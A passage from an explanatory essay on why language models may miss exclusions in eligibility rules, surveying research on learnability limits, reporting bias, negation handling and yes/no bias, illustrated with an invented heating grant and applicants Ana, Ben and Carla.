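However, the learner may end up using a smaller and smaller part of the true set. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that this is usually unavoidable. They call a generator consistent if, as its training sample grows, the probability that it can produce anything invalid or already seen falls to zero. It has breadth if the probability that it can produce every unseen valid item rises to one. For any list of candidate sets that fails Angluin's condition, no next-word generator can have both properties. If one did, a learner could check which items the generator was able to produce and compare them with the candidates to identify the true set, which Gold and Angluin had shown to be impossible.

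For the grant, this means that a model that never lists ineligible people must leave out some eligible kinds of people, although leaving Carla off a list is less harmful than telling her that she doesn't qualify. Allowing the model to miss a finite number of valid items does not help if the set of outputs it can produce must eventually stop changing.

Random examples don't remove the obstacle either. Kalavasis and colleagues build on a 1988 result by Angluin, in which the examples come at random but the learner doesn't know how probable each one is. If a list doesn't meet the condition, every learner can still fail with probability at least one third. The size principle led to a clear answer about the income limit because the learner could rightly assume that each qualifying example was equally likely to be chosen. A model that reads public descriptions usually doesn't know how the writers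 picked their examples.

Kalavasis and colleagues show that a learner can achieve both consistency and breadth for every countable list of candidates if it also sees negative examples, which are items from outside the set, marked as such. The learner can try the candidates in order, because an example from outside the true set will eventually rule out a guess that is too wide, and an example from inside will rule out one that is too narrow. They suggest that feedback after pretraining, which can mark answers as wrong, may therefore be crucial for reducing false output without making a model repetitive. For the heating grant, a published list of refusals with reasons would provide negative examples.

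These guarantees are about what happens eventually. *Language Generation* (2025) points out that the time to reach reliable output can depend arbitrarily on the target and the order of the examples, so the original theorem gives no useful estimate of how much data a learner needs. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) studies a list of sets that each contain everything except a finite number of items, which closely resembles a rule with exclusions. A generator can learn to avoid the exceptions in the limit, but there is no guarantee about its errors within any fixed period. Identifying the exact set is impossible because the rule "everyone may enter" has no tell-tale. Any visitors the learner has seen would fit equally well with a rule that bars one person it hasn't seen.

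The original game also assumes that every valid item eventually appears, which may not hold for someone as unusual as Carla. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) drops this assumption and lets the adversary hide part of the set forever. It measures a generator by its precision, the share of its output that is valid, and its recall, the share of valid items it covers. For eligibility, low precision would mean false grants, and low recall would mean that the generator never names some eligible people.

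A bigger difference is that chatbot users choose the case. A generator can avoid mistakes by describing only people like Ana, but Ben wants to know about his own case. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to prompts, where the learner has to continue a string that someone else supplies. This is closer to answering a question, although a valid continuation could still be evasive.

### What people infer from a list of permissions

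People often have to decide whether an act is allowed when no rule mentions it. Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, tested whether people then assume natural liberty, where anything the rules do not forbid is allowed, or residual prohibition, where anything they do not permit is forbidden. They predicted that the choice would depend on the rules people had learned, because a helpful teacher mentions what the learner could not otherwise guess. Such a teacher lists prohibitions when most things are allowed and permissions when most things are forbidden. As predicted, participants who had learned prohibitions tended to assume natural liberty, and those who had learned permissions tended to assume residual prohibition.

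Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the test with 80 adults, who read about mice on a farm with four barns. Half learned that mice may visit the red and yellow barns, and the other half learned that mice must not visit those two. All then rated, from 1 to 6, how permissible it was for a mouse to visit the green barn. The average rating was 1.93 among those who had learned permissions and 5.74 among those who had learned prohibitions.

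Children aged four to six showed a weaker form of the same pattern. After hearing two permissions, 23 of 34 said that Marky could not go into the green barn, a result just short of statistical significance. After two prohibitions, 25 of 35 said that he could. When the rules were obligations, such as "mice have to go into the red barn", 23 of 33 children considered the green barn off limits, while adults leaned slightly towards allowing it.

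The inference from permissions to a general ban may be the more fragile of the two. In two of the earlier experiments reported in *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (Gaus and Nichols, 2017), participants who had learned permissions answered no differently from chance, while those who had learned prohibitions clearly favoured liberty. One participant assumed that if the green barn were off limits, "there would be a rule specifying that". People who learned one permission and one prohibition also tended towards liberty, though Nichols and Gaus found this tendency weaker when an act might cause harm.

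Gaus and Nichols defend natural liberty as the better default for open, changing societies, but *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty* rejects Gaus's case for such a presumption. The dispute is about conduct and matters little for claims to public money.

A leaflet that lists only who can get a benefit resembles the permission condition. Readers who respond as the adults did will assume that unlisted groups do not qualify. This has the same effect as reading "if" as "only if", and it doesn't stop Ben either. The main USDA page is closer to the mixed condition because it states who qualifies and names five exclusions. If readers lean towards liberty there too, listing some exclusions could make them more likely to wrongly treat excluded groups the page doesn't name, such as strikers, as eligible.

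In the farm story, Stegall and colleagues told the adults that the mice's rule book "has only two rules", which encourages them to treat the list as complete. USDA's benefits page, however, warns of further requirements. A version for language models should therefore include the story both with and without the statement that there are only two rules, and should also ask whether a mouse with some unusual feature may visit the red barn. The question about the green barn tests how a model treats Dora, who falls outside the stated permission. Only the question about the unusual mouse resembles Ben's case, where a general permission appears to apply and the text doesn't mention an exclusion.

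## Reporting bias in language models: colours and events

The second link in the omission hypothesis is that models fail to learn what their training text leaves out. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on everyday facts, such as the colour of a banana or how often people breathe. These facts make good tests because people seldom write them down and the right answer is rarely in dispute.

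### What people bother to write

Before language models, programs that extracted general knowledge from text usually treated a claim as more likely to be true or typical if many texts contained it. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, showed that this method can go badly wrong. In a large collection of books, news and blogs, a program called Knext had found nearly a million instances of the claim that people may have eyes, but fewer than 1,600 of the claim that they may have spleens. They also counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

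| More frequent in text | Less frequent in text | In life |
|---|---|---|
| "murdered" (2,843,529) | "breathed" (725,034) | Everyone breathes |
| "was late" (368,922) | "was on time" (23,997) | Not measured, but punctuality is hardly that rare |
| Plane crashes or accidents (603,933) | Motorcycle crashes or accidents (269,158) | 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in the US in 2006 |
| "won the race" (66,011) | "lost the race" (10,430) | Most races have at least as many losers as winners |

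They give two reasons for the mismatch. The first comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, so they leave out what the listener already knows or can work out. The second is that people write about what interests them, so even an unusual fact, like a scratch on someone's left arm, can go unreported if nobody cares about it.

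Reporting bias can favour either bad or good news. People write more about lateness than punctuality, but more about winning than losing. The omission hypothesis depends on exclusions being under-reported, which doesn't follow from reporting bias alone. A newspaper may well report that a pensioner was refused a heating grant and ignore a thousand routine payments. Ben's exclusion in the invented heating grant is probably more like the scratch, since it matters to few readers and makes a dull story.

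Gordon and Van Durme also point out that text can imply facts it doesn't state. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" suggests that such crashes usually hurt people. Similarly, a complaint like "I'm on a low income, but they turned me down because my rent includes heating" would reveal both a condition and an exclusion, even if no official page mentioned the exclusion.

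### The first tests on language models

A language model can combine clues from many sentences, so it might avoid a bias that makes simple counts unreliable. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested this with BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in a missing word, and GPT-2, which predicts the next one. They gave the models openings such as "The person is" and compared the scores for different verbs with published statistics on how often those actions happen in an American's life.

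The models did better than raw counts on some common actions, such as blinking and eating, and worse on others, such as thinking and breathing. They also exaggerated rare events. Their scores for dying were higher than its frequency in reality and even in text. Shwartz and Choi compared whole distributions using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. Raw counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both 3.77, so by this measure all three models were further from reality than the counts.

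The models' training text probably explains some of the differences between them. BERT was trained partly on Wikipedia, which has many entries about dead people, and it overestimated how often people die. RoBERTa was trained on web text and overestimated how often newsworthy events happen, such as people being murdered or arrested.

Shwartz and Choi also had models continue short stories. After "The man turned on the faucet", one version of GPT-2 produced running water under two settings and "the man's blood was sprayed everywhere" under a third. On a test with two possible causes or effects, the best model was right 61 per cent of the time, while always picking the more common answer position would have scored 55 per cent. Adding sentences about disappointed expectations, a kind of clue Gordon and Van Durme had recommended, usually made the results worse, partly because the models handled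 negation badly.

Colours gave a cleaner test. For *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked online workers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. They sorted the objects by whether they have one typical colour (such as carrots), a few (apples) or almost any (shirts). In Google's digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana". Writers also named a colour in only 5.6 per cent of mentions of single-colour objects, compared with 20.3 per cent for objects that can be any colour.

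Counting colours in those books gave the right main colour for 43.9 per cent of the single-colour objects. The best versions of RoBERTa, GPT-2 and ALBERT were right for 42.9, 40.4 and 34.3 per cent, even though Paik and colleagues tried several wordings and kept the best result for each object. The models' colours matched the distorted pattern in text more closely than they matched people's judgements. Models that had also trained on images did better, but the bias did not disappear.

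### What changed with larger models

The models in these experiments were small. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the colour test on much larger ones, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. The table gives the results for four sizes of GPT-3, each given five worked examples before the question. The sizes are estimates, made outside OpenAI, of the number of parameters, which are essentially the model's weights. The last two columns show how closely the model's ranking of colours matched people's judgements and the counts from books, with 100 meaning perfect agreement.

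| Parameters | Main colour correct | Agreement with people | Agreement with book counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 20.5% | 25.4 | 42.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 28.8% | 37.1 | 51.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 42.4% | 47.1 | 57.1 |
| 175 billion | 63.1% | 62.3 | 55.9 |

As GPT-3 grew, its answers at first agreed more with both people and the book counts. At the largest size, agreement with people kept rising, but agreement with the counts fell. The largest PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, was right on 64.9 per cent of all objects, compared with 36.3 per cent for the counts. On single-colour objects, where Paik and colleagues had expected reporting bias to be worst, the largest GPT-3 reached 82.3 per cent and the largest PaLM 80.8 per cent. Liu and colleagues examined ten of PaLM's errors on these objects and found only one clear mistake, a red picnic basket.

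Without worked examples, the same PaLM model got only 42.6 per cent of all objects right. Five examples can't teach a model the colours of 521 objects, so it must already have stored much of that information. A small test with a single wording could have made the low score look like an effect of missing text, when the problem was getting the model to produce what it had stored.

It's less clear how the larger models learned the colours. Liu and colleagues point out that their counts cover only phrases of two or three words, from books that may differ from the training data. A writer may have explained in a longer passage that bananas are usually yellow, and larger models may be better at memorising such passages. The models may also have learned that "most bananas" calls for a different colour from "a banana". The experiment shows that scale helped, but not whether the larger models inferred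 the colours or memorised them.

### Impossible and merely unlikely events

Colour tests measure knowledge of what is typical. Eligibility also involves a boundary between what can and can't happen, and experiments on events come closer to testing that boundary. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) gave five models pairs of sentences and compared the probabilities each model assigned to them. In 128 pairs, the less plausible sentence was usually impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher" against "The teacher bought the laptop". In another 129, it was only unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny" against "The nanny tutored the boy".

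The models scored the plausible sentence higher in 93 to 98 per cent of the laptop pairs but only 74 to 84 per cent of the nanny pairs. People's average ratings were higher for the plausible sentence in 100 per cent of the laptop pairs and 95 per cent of the nanny pairs. In a wider set of seven models, larger ones did steadily better on the nanny pairs, but even one with 30 billion parameters did worse than people. A benefit exclusion is more like the nanny pairs, because a barred applicant looks as ordinary as an eligible one. For example, it would not be absurd for a tenant like Ben to receive a heating grant, even if the rules exclude him.

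In the laptop pairs, the possible event was also the typical one, so a model could succeed by recognising what usually happens. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) separated possibility from typicality. In one of their pairs, a guest discovers the cure for a disease, which is odd but possible, or a medication discovers it, which is impossible even though the word "medication" is closely related to the topic. They tested base models, which have had only pretraining, from families including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen. On pairs of this kind, the hardest in the study, every model preferred the impossible sentence at least about half the time, in both English and Mandarin.

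Michaelov and colleagues followed ten models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters through training, and none did better than chance on the hardest pairs, regardless of size. If anything, the larger models got worse as training went on. The test sets are small, with 154 English and 57 Mandarin pairs for each comparison, and all the impossible sentences give an inanimate object a role that only a living thing can fill.

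If a model judged eligibility in the same way, it would wrongly accept some people and wrongly reject others. Ben, a tenant whose rent includes heating, might look eligible for a heating grant because his description shares a lot of vocabulary with it. A person living on a houseboat might look ineligible despite qualifying, because they seem out of place in a text about heating. However, Michaelov and colleagues measured sentence probabilities and deliberately left out models trained to answer questions.

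A sentence's probability may also be a poor guide to what a model has learned. *Shades of Zero* (2025), which tested both people and language models, found that people rate impossible and inconceivable events as about equally unlikely, with both near zero, but can still tell them apart. For instance, baking a cake in a freezer is impossible, while baking one inside a sigh is inconceivable.

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the same kind of distinction in models' internal activity. They gave a model pairs of sentences from different categories, such as one describing a probable event and one describing an impossible event, and recorded its activity at the final full stop. They averaged the differences between the paired recordings to get a direction that separated the two categories, then used it to classify new pairs from other datasets. In models with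 at least 2 billion parameters, this worked as well as sentence probability or better, sometimes by a wide margin, and this held for pairs chosen to be misleading. Results for smaller models were much less clear.

The distinction between improbable and impossible events appeared last, both as models grew and as training progressed. A model can therefore hold information about what is possible that its word probabilities don't reliably reflect. So a wrong answer or a low probability for the correct refusal is weak evidence that the model never learned the exclusion. Lepori and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that changing a model's activity along these directions changes what it writes, which suggests the model uses the information.

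### Tests on people and pictures

Reporting bias also affects descriptions of people, which are part of any text about eligibility. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez (2025), in *Introducing MARB*, explain it through markedness, the tendency to mention a feature only when it departs from what readers expect. A caption writer may describe one child as "a little girl" and another as "an Asian girl". The first phrase could describe either child, but readers tend to assume the race that is the local default. In a 20-billion-word collection of online news, mostly American, "Black" came before "woman" more than three times as often as "white" did.

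They then added descriptions of race, sexuality or gender identity to ordinary sentences and measured how much less probable each addition made the sentence. Six models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, showed signs of the same bias towards mentioning marginalised identities. For the heating grant, the comparable default is that a tenant pays for heating separately. A story about "a tenant who got the grant" would not mention Carla's arrangement, and readers and models might assume the usual one.

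*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of whether scale can overcome an omission. It examines models that connect pictures with text, and covers four things that people tend to leave out of captions: where objects are in relation to each other, how many there are, what comes before or after, and what is absent. The paper estimates that only 0.1 per cent of captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion from the web, actually describe a spatial relation and 0.1 per cent an absence, while the word "black" alone appears in 3.2 per cent.

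They tested 32 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, with different sizes and amounts of training. More computing power helped somewhat with counting but not with spatial relations or before and after. In the negation test, a model had to choose the one true caption from four, each saying that the object in the picture did not have some property. The error rate stayed at about 87 per cent, worse than the 75 per cent expected from guessing, because the models tended to ignore "not" and choose a property the object had.

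Commercial models from 2024 did much better. OpenAI's o1 answered 97.6 per cent of the spatial questions correctly but only 64.7 per cent of the negation questions, while two human experts working together got everything right. Newer models may have caught up with the experts. Because the developers don't publish their training data, outsiders can't tell how much of o1's advantage came from scale and how much from data chosen to fill gaps.

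Kamath and colleagues also showed that people leave these things out by habit. They had people caption the same 100 images under different instructions. Two per cent of the captions described an absence under a standard captioning project's instructions, compared with 52 per cent when the instructions asked for absences. Requiring longer captions just produced more of what people already tended to mention. Captions written by a language model had similar gaps, so collecting more machine-written text might not fill them.

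Kamath and colleagues' explanation for why colours are easier also helps reconcile their result with Liu's. A model can learn "black" from black shoes and apply it to a black horse because the two are much the same colour. It can apply less of what it learns from "before a game" to "before an exam" because the two look nothing alike.

### Can scale supply a legal cut-off?

None of these experiments involved eligibility rules, so applying their results to benefits is an untested argument. It starts from the fact that a model could work out a banana's colour without ever reading "bananas are yellow". Recipes may tell cooks to wait until the skin turns yellow, and texts about green bananas often mention that they aren't ripe. A larger model can plausibly combine more of these clues.

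The heating grant's income limit is €20,000, but the town could as easily have chosen €19,000 or €22,000. Facts about heating, poverty or the town don't determine the figure, so even a larger model can't infer it unless the training text states the limit or gives the incomes of enough recipients to narrow it down. Greater scale may therefore help a model infer a banana's colour when the text omits it, but not a legal cut-off.

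Many exclusions fall between the two. Tenants like Ben have no separate heating bill, so a capable model might guess that a heating grant excludes them, particularly if it has read about similar schemes elsewhere. In a town without that exclusion, the guess would give Ben a false denial. It would also be wrong for Carla unless the model guessed the exception too. Greater scale could therefore replace some false grants with false denials. SNAP's exception for some strikers' households would be even harder to guess.

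A good objection to this argument is that larger models may know that bananas are yellow because they remember a sentence that smaller models forgot. If so, scale works through memory, and a model can memorise an arbitrary number as well as a colour. It may, for example, have read the rule about strikers in the SNAP regulation itself. The argument would then apply only to rules that are missing from the training text or that changed after the developers collected it.

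The vision results raise a different difficulty for the argument, because they suggest that a model may not learn to use the information needed to fill a gap even when it is available. People can easily see whether a cup is to the left of a plate, but larger versions of CLIP did not learn to match such pictures with the correct captions. A test of the argument could compare models of different sizes on exclusions with an obvious purpose and on arbitrary cut-offs that the training text states equally often. If the argument is right, the larger models should improve more on the exclusions with an obvious purpose, and some of their remaining errors should come from applying the usual exclusion to schemes that lack it.

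## How language models handle "not"

Some of a model's training text, such as regulations and carefully written web pages, does state exclusions. These statements help only if the model learns what words like "cannot" mean and applies that meaning. Otherwise, it may wrongly tell Ben that he qualifies, and the error would come from how it handles negation rather than from an omission in the text.

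### A common word and rarer facts

Negation is common in the kinds of text language models learn from. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) cites counts that found negation in over 28 per cent of sentences in books, 27 per cent in conversations, over 13 per cent in biomedical papers and about 9 per cent in Wikipedia. If models mishandle "not", a general shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation.

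Particular negative facts can still be rare in text. People often write "I don't know" but rarely write that lions don't live in the ocean. Rules also exclude people in words other than "not", such as "ineligible", "forbid" or "with the exception of". In Tan and Blanco's collection from Wikipedia, "not" makes up about 42 per cent of the single-word negations and "forbid" only 0.03 per cent. A model could therefore handle "not" well but be less reliable with the vocabulary that officials use.

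### From missing words to contradictory sentences

In the first tests, models filled in a missing word. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, found that models such as BERT completed "Birds cannot" with "fly". Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, used items from an older experiment on people, which contrasted sentences like "A salmon is a fish" and "A salmon is not a fish". She reported "clear failures with the meaning of negation" but warned that her test sets were small. *Life after BERT* (2022) describes the error as very common in BERT.

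Larger models did not handle negation better at first. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) measured how often models wrongly completed factual sentences containing a negation. Among the GPT-Neo models, the smallest, with 125 million parameters, did best. Truong and colleagues link this to larger models memorising more of their training text, so that they produce a familiar phrase whether or not the sentence negates it. Larger models had done better on the colours of bananas, probably for a similar reason.

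*Say What You Mean!* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models know negative facts in one setting and ignore them in another. It used 4,000 combinations such as "lion, located at, ocean", half true and half false. In one task, the model answered a yes-or-no question ("Do lions live in the ocean?"). In the other, it wrote a short factual sentence from the keywords and had to add a negation if the combination was false. A program checked each sentence for negation, and it agreed with a manual check in 97 per cent of 200 cases.

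After two worked examples, the smaller of two Flan-T5 models correctly answered "no" to 84.0 per cent of the questions about false combinations, but included the necessary negation in only 19.4 per cent of its sentences. For example, it would answer "no" when asked whether lions live in the ocean, but write a sentence saying that they do. ChatGPT scored 82.0 per cent on the questions and 69.8 per cent on the sentences after two examples, and 85.7 and 78.4 per cent after ten. GPT-3 made the opposite mistake after ten examples, adding negations to most of the true combinations as well as the false ones.

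Chen and colleagues attribute the contradictions to shortcuts learned in pretraining and to the rarity of negative facts in text. This partly supports the omission hypothesis, since models trained on text that seldom states a negative fact seem inclined to write the positive version. But the models mostly answered correctly when asked directly, so they had learned or worked out the facts. Letting them reason first also reduced the contradictions. A model might likewise tell Ben that he doesn't qualify for the heating grant and then write a leaflet inviting tenants like him to apply.

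Asking a model outright for exclusions can also produce wrong answers. Arnaout and Razniewski (2023), in *Can large language models generate salient negative statements?*, asked ChatGPT for lists of interesting things that are not true of a person, place or activity. When it had no examples to follow, 60 per cent of its statements were correct, and another 11 per cent contained a negative word but had a positive meaning, like "Lebanon isn't devoid of historical sites". Such statements made up 14 per cent of those written by people paid to do the same task. A list of who can't get a grant could contain similar errors, such as "Pensioners are not excluded".

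### Reacting to "not" and still answering wrongly

A wrong answer doesn't show whether a model failed to detect the "not" or detected it but gave it too little weight. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separate the two possibilities in *How Language Models Process Negation* by using pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The model gives every possible next word a score, and the researchers compare the scores for "frog" and "mammal".

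The gap is the score of "mammal" minus the score of "frog". The model is accurate on the negated sentence if the gap is above zero, meaning "mammal" scores higher. It is sensitive to the negation if the gap is larger with "not" than without it, regardless of which word scores higher. For example, the gap might be −5 without "not" and −1 with it. Because the scores are on a logarithmic scale, "frog" goes from about 148 times as probable as "mammal" to about 2.7 times. The negation has a large effect, but the model is still inaccurate because "frog" scores higher.

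Zhou and colleagues tested six openly available models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on 648 such pairs. Accuracy was 92 to 97 per cent on the plain sentences but only 45 to 58 per cent on the negated ones, where guessing between the two words would give 50. Sensitivity was 95 to 98 per cent. A high score is easy to reach on this measure because it counts even the slightest shift in the right direction, but the result rules out the possibility that these models simply skip the word "not".

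Zhou and colleagues then looked for what was overriding it. A model processes text in a series of layers, and components called attention heads carry information from one word's position to another. The researchers blocked the heads from a chosen layer onwards, so that the end of the sentence could no longer take in information from the words before it, apart from a marker at the start. This raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on negated sentences from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent and Mistral's from 45.2 to 65.9. Some heads in the middle and later layers had evidently been making "frog" more likely because it is associated with "amphibian". The models still got about a third of the negated sentences wrong, and the reported figures slightly overstate the method's benefit because they are for whichever layer worked best.

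The shortcut seems to form early in pretraining. In copies of one model, OLMo 2, saved during pretraining, accuracy on negated sentences first fell sharply and later partly recovered, while the model was sensitive to "not" from early on. A model might similarly learn that "low income" goes with "eligible" before it learns to let a "cannot" in the same sentence override that association. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this, and their sentences involve everyday categories rather than rules.

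When Llama and Mistral answered correctly, they mostly did so by building a representation of the negated phrase. Given "not gas", for example, attention heads in the middle layers promoted words like "solid". Zhou and colleagues found signs of this in more than 80 per cent of the examples. In more than 30 per cent, they found signs that the model also suppressed the idea being negated. These percentages are approximate because another language model judged which words were related.

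Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave a different account in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, using questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the plain question correctly, they checked whether it gave the same answer to the negated one. The eight models did so in 37 to 71 per cent of cases. Recent commercial models still have this problem. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer 52 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40 per cent of the time. However, the questions are odd, and a model may sometimes have treated the "not" as a mistake.

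In Gemma 3, "not" weakened the retrieval of "Madrid" and boosted a favoured alternative, such as "Paris". The model did not seem to use the fact that Madrid is the capital to determine what to rule out. In one important attention head, the share of attention going to words like "Spain" fell from 36 to 9 per cent when the model succeeded, but only from 38 to 17 per cent when it failed. Both accounts may be right for their own material, because "not gas" has a natural opposite that a model can represent, whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city open.

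Yoon and colleagues also found that the more confident models had been in an answer, the more often they repeated it. This suggests that pages omitting an exclusion could mislead a model even when other text states it. If hundreds of pages say that low-income residents get the heating grant and one adds that tenants like Ben cannot, the model may be so confident in "yes" that the single "cannot" does not change its answer. Nobody has tested this on eligibility rules, but it would be easy to do by varying how often the training text states the general rule.

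### "Should" and "should not"

Katherine Elkins and Jon Chun ran two audits of how language models handle negation in moral advice. In one, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), they gave 16 models 14 dilemmas from areas such as medicine, finance and war. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model reads a proposal that he should rob the store, or that he should not, and answers "agree" or "disagree". Two longer wordings add the goal of saving his daughter. Each model answered each version of each dilemma 30 times, for about 27,000 decisions.

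Agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" both count as endorsing the action. A model that answers consistently would get the same score under both wordings. The table gives the average endorsement across all the dilemmas.

| Proposal | Four small open models | Eight US commercial models | Four Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should do it | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| They should not do it | 77% | 34% | 21% |
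| They should pursue the goal even if it means doing it | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| They should not pursue the goal if it means doing it | 100% | 57% | 44% |

The other audit, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), covers 23 models and 39,975 decisions. Endorsement among its eight small open models rose from 29 per cent under "should" to 80 per cent under "should not" and 97 per cent under the last wording. Elkins and Chun concluded that models respond to "rob the store" and ignore the "not". Other researchers have since repeated the figures of 77 and 100 per cent as the rates at which open models endorse prohibited actions.

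The latest version of the 16-model audit undercuts that reading. Two people read a sample of 198 responses, including the models' explanations, and coded what each response recommended. The scoring had counted 102 of these responses as endorsements, but 39 of the 102 did not endorse the action, and 25 of those 39 opposed it. After Elkins and Chun adjusted for this, the endorsement rate was 34 per cent under "should", 26 per cent under "should not" and 42 per cent under the last wording. Under the negated wordings, the adjusted rate was nearly the same for all three groups of models, at 32 to 36 per cent.

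The answer format probably caused much of the confusion. The models had to give their verdict before their reasons, and they were not told exactly what they were agreeing or disagreeing with. A model could answer "disagree" to "should not rob the store" and then explain that robbery is wrong. The explanation contradicted the verdict in 13 per cent of all coded responses and in 32 per cent of those from the small open models. The small models are clearly unreliable on such questions, but they did not recommend robbery in three-quarters of their answers.

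Rejecting both wordings can also be reasonable. Someone who thinks an act is permissible but not required would disagree both with the claim that a person should do it and with the claim that they should not. But only one of the 198 coded responses took that position.

To test whether a model ignores "not" or just agrees with whatever it reads, Elkins and Chun add the shares of "should" and "should not" proposals it agrees with, then subtract 1. A consistent model scores 0, one that agrees with everything scores +1, and one that rejects everything scores −1. The US models scored −0.08 and the Chinese models +0.16, so both groups were fairly close to consistent on average. The small open models scored −0.54 because they agreed with only about a quarter of the proposals, with or without "not". A tendency to agree can't explain this pattern, which Elkins and Chun call blindness to negation,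 but a habit of answering "disagree" would produce the same numbers.

A score of 0 can also be misleading, because a model that ignored "not" completely and agreed with half of all proposals would score 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, the same as a consistent model. Telling the two apart requires cases with known answers, such as Ana, who gets the heating grant, and Ben, who doesn't.

| Statement | Correct response | Knows the rule but ignores "not" | Always agrees | Always disagrees |
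|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana can get the grant | Agree | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| Ana cannot get the grant | Disagree | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| Ben can get the grant | Disagree | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Ben cannot get the grant | Agree | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |

Each faulty model gets two of the four right and makes one false grant and one false denial. On a test that used only statements with "can", the model that ignores "not" would look competent.

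Reasoning before answering helps some models. For the 16-model audit, Elkins and Chun measured the swing between a model's highest and lowest endorsement rates across the four wordings. The version of Grok 4.1 that reasons had an average swing of 20 percentage points, compared with 47 for the version that doesn't. The larger audit found smaller gains in other families, and reasoning made some cases worse. Swings were larger for financial dilemmas than for medical ones, but the evidence for this difference is weak because each area had only two dilemmas.

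### Leaning towards yes or no

The audits used moral dilemmas, which have no agreed answers, so their results don't allow a table like the one for Ana and Ben. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) uses logic questions, which have correct answers and so allow such a table. For example, if Savir is probably going to be at a party, it follows that he might be there but not that he certainly will be. The researchers put such questions to 29 models in plain and negated forms, with step-by-step reasoning switched off where possible.

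Most models consistently favoured either "yes" or "no". Hasan and colleagues measure this lean by subtracting a model's accuracy on questions where the correct answer is "no" from its accuracy where the correct answer is "yes". The results ran from +0.84 for the smallest Qwen3 model, which answered "yes" to nearly everything, to −0.66 for a small version of Gemma 4. Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and fourteen towards "no". Only nine scored above 50 per cent on both kinds of question, and seven of these leaned towards "no", including Claude Opus 4.7. The lean also appeared in questions without any negation, so trouble with "not" is not its only cause.

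Accuracy depended heavily on the form of the negation. Across all the models, it was 52.3 per cent when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", and 33.6 per cent when it used "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5 to 17.5 per cent, and it began answering "yes" to most of the questions. This may be more reasonable than it seems, since "Is it not correct that …?" often invites agreement in ordinary English. People also ask about benefits this way. A "yes" to "Don't I qualify for the grant?" could mean that they do or that they don't, so a test that scores only the first word may record the wrong meaning.

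Other evidence points more firmly towards "no". Song, Yu and Yoon (2024), in *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, gave three models a passage and asked whether a statement was true according to it. Each question produced a true statement and a false one, which needed the same knowledge to judge. In one example, ChatGPT read about quartz and rejected both the claim that it could be useful to humans without plants and oxygen and the claim that it couldn't. Leaving aside unclear replies, the models made these errors:

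| Model | True statements rejected | False statements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | 47% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 26% | 18% |

The lean towards "no" also appeared in plain yes-or-no questions, where GPT-4 gave 324 wrong "no" answers and 93 wrong "yes" answers. When the models first rewrote the passage and the question, ChatGPT gave fewer wrong "no" answers but GPT-4 gave more. These models date from 2023, but Hasan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Braun that also found a lean towards "no" in English, using nearly 38,000 variations of questions about legal texts.

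A lean towards "yes" or "no" can produce either false grants or false denials, depending on the question. Most people ask "Can I get the grant?", so a model that leans towards "no" will mainly produce false denials for people like Ana, and one that leans towards "yes" will mainly produce false grants for people like Ben. If Ben asks "Am I excluded?", the effect reverses, and the model that leans towards "no" answers that he isn't. The sceptical models in Song's experiment could make the same mistake. Given the full rule and the true statement "Ben cannot get the grant", a model that rejects statements too readily would label the statement false.

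## Applying exceptions when the full rules are given

A model given every clause of a rule in its prompt may still mishandle a "not", or it may understand each sentence but combine them incorrectly. Forty years ago, computer scientists worked out the steps for combining a rule with its exclusions and exceptions when they turned a British law into a program.

### A law that runs as a program

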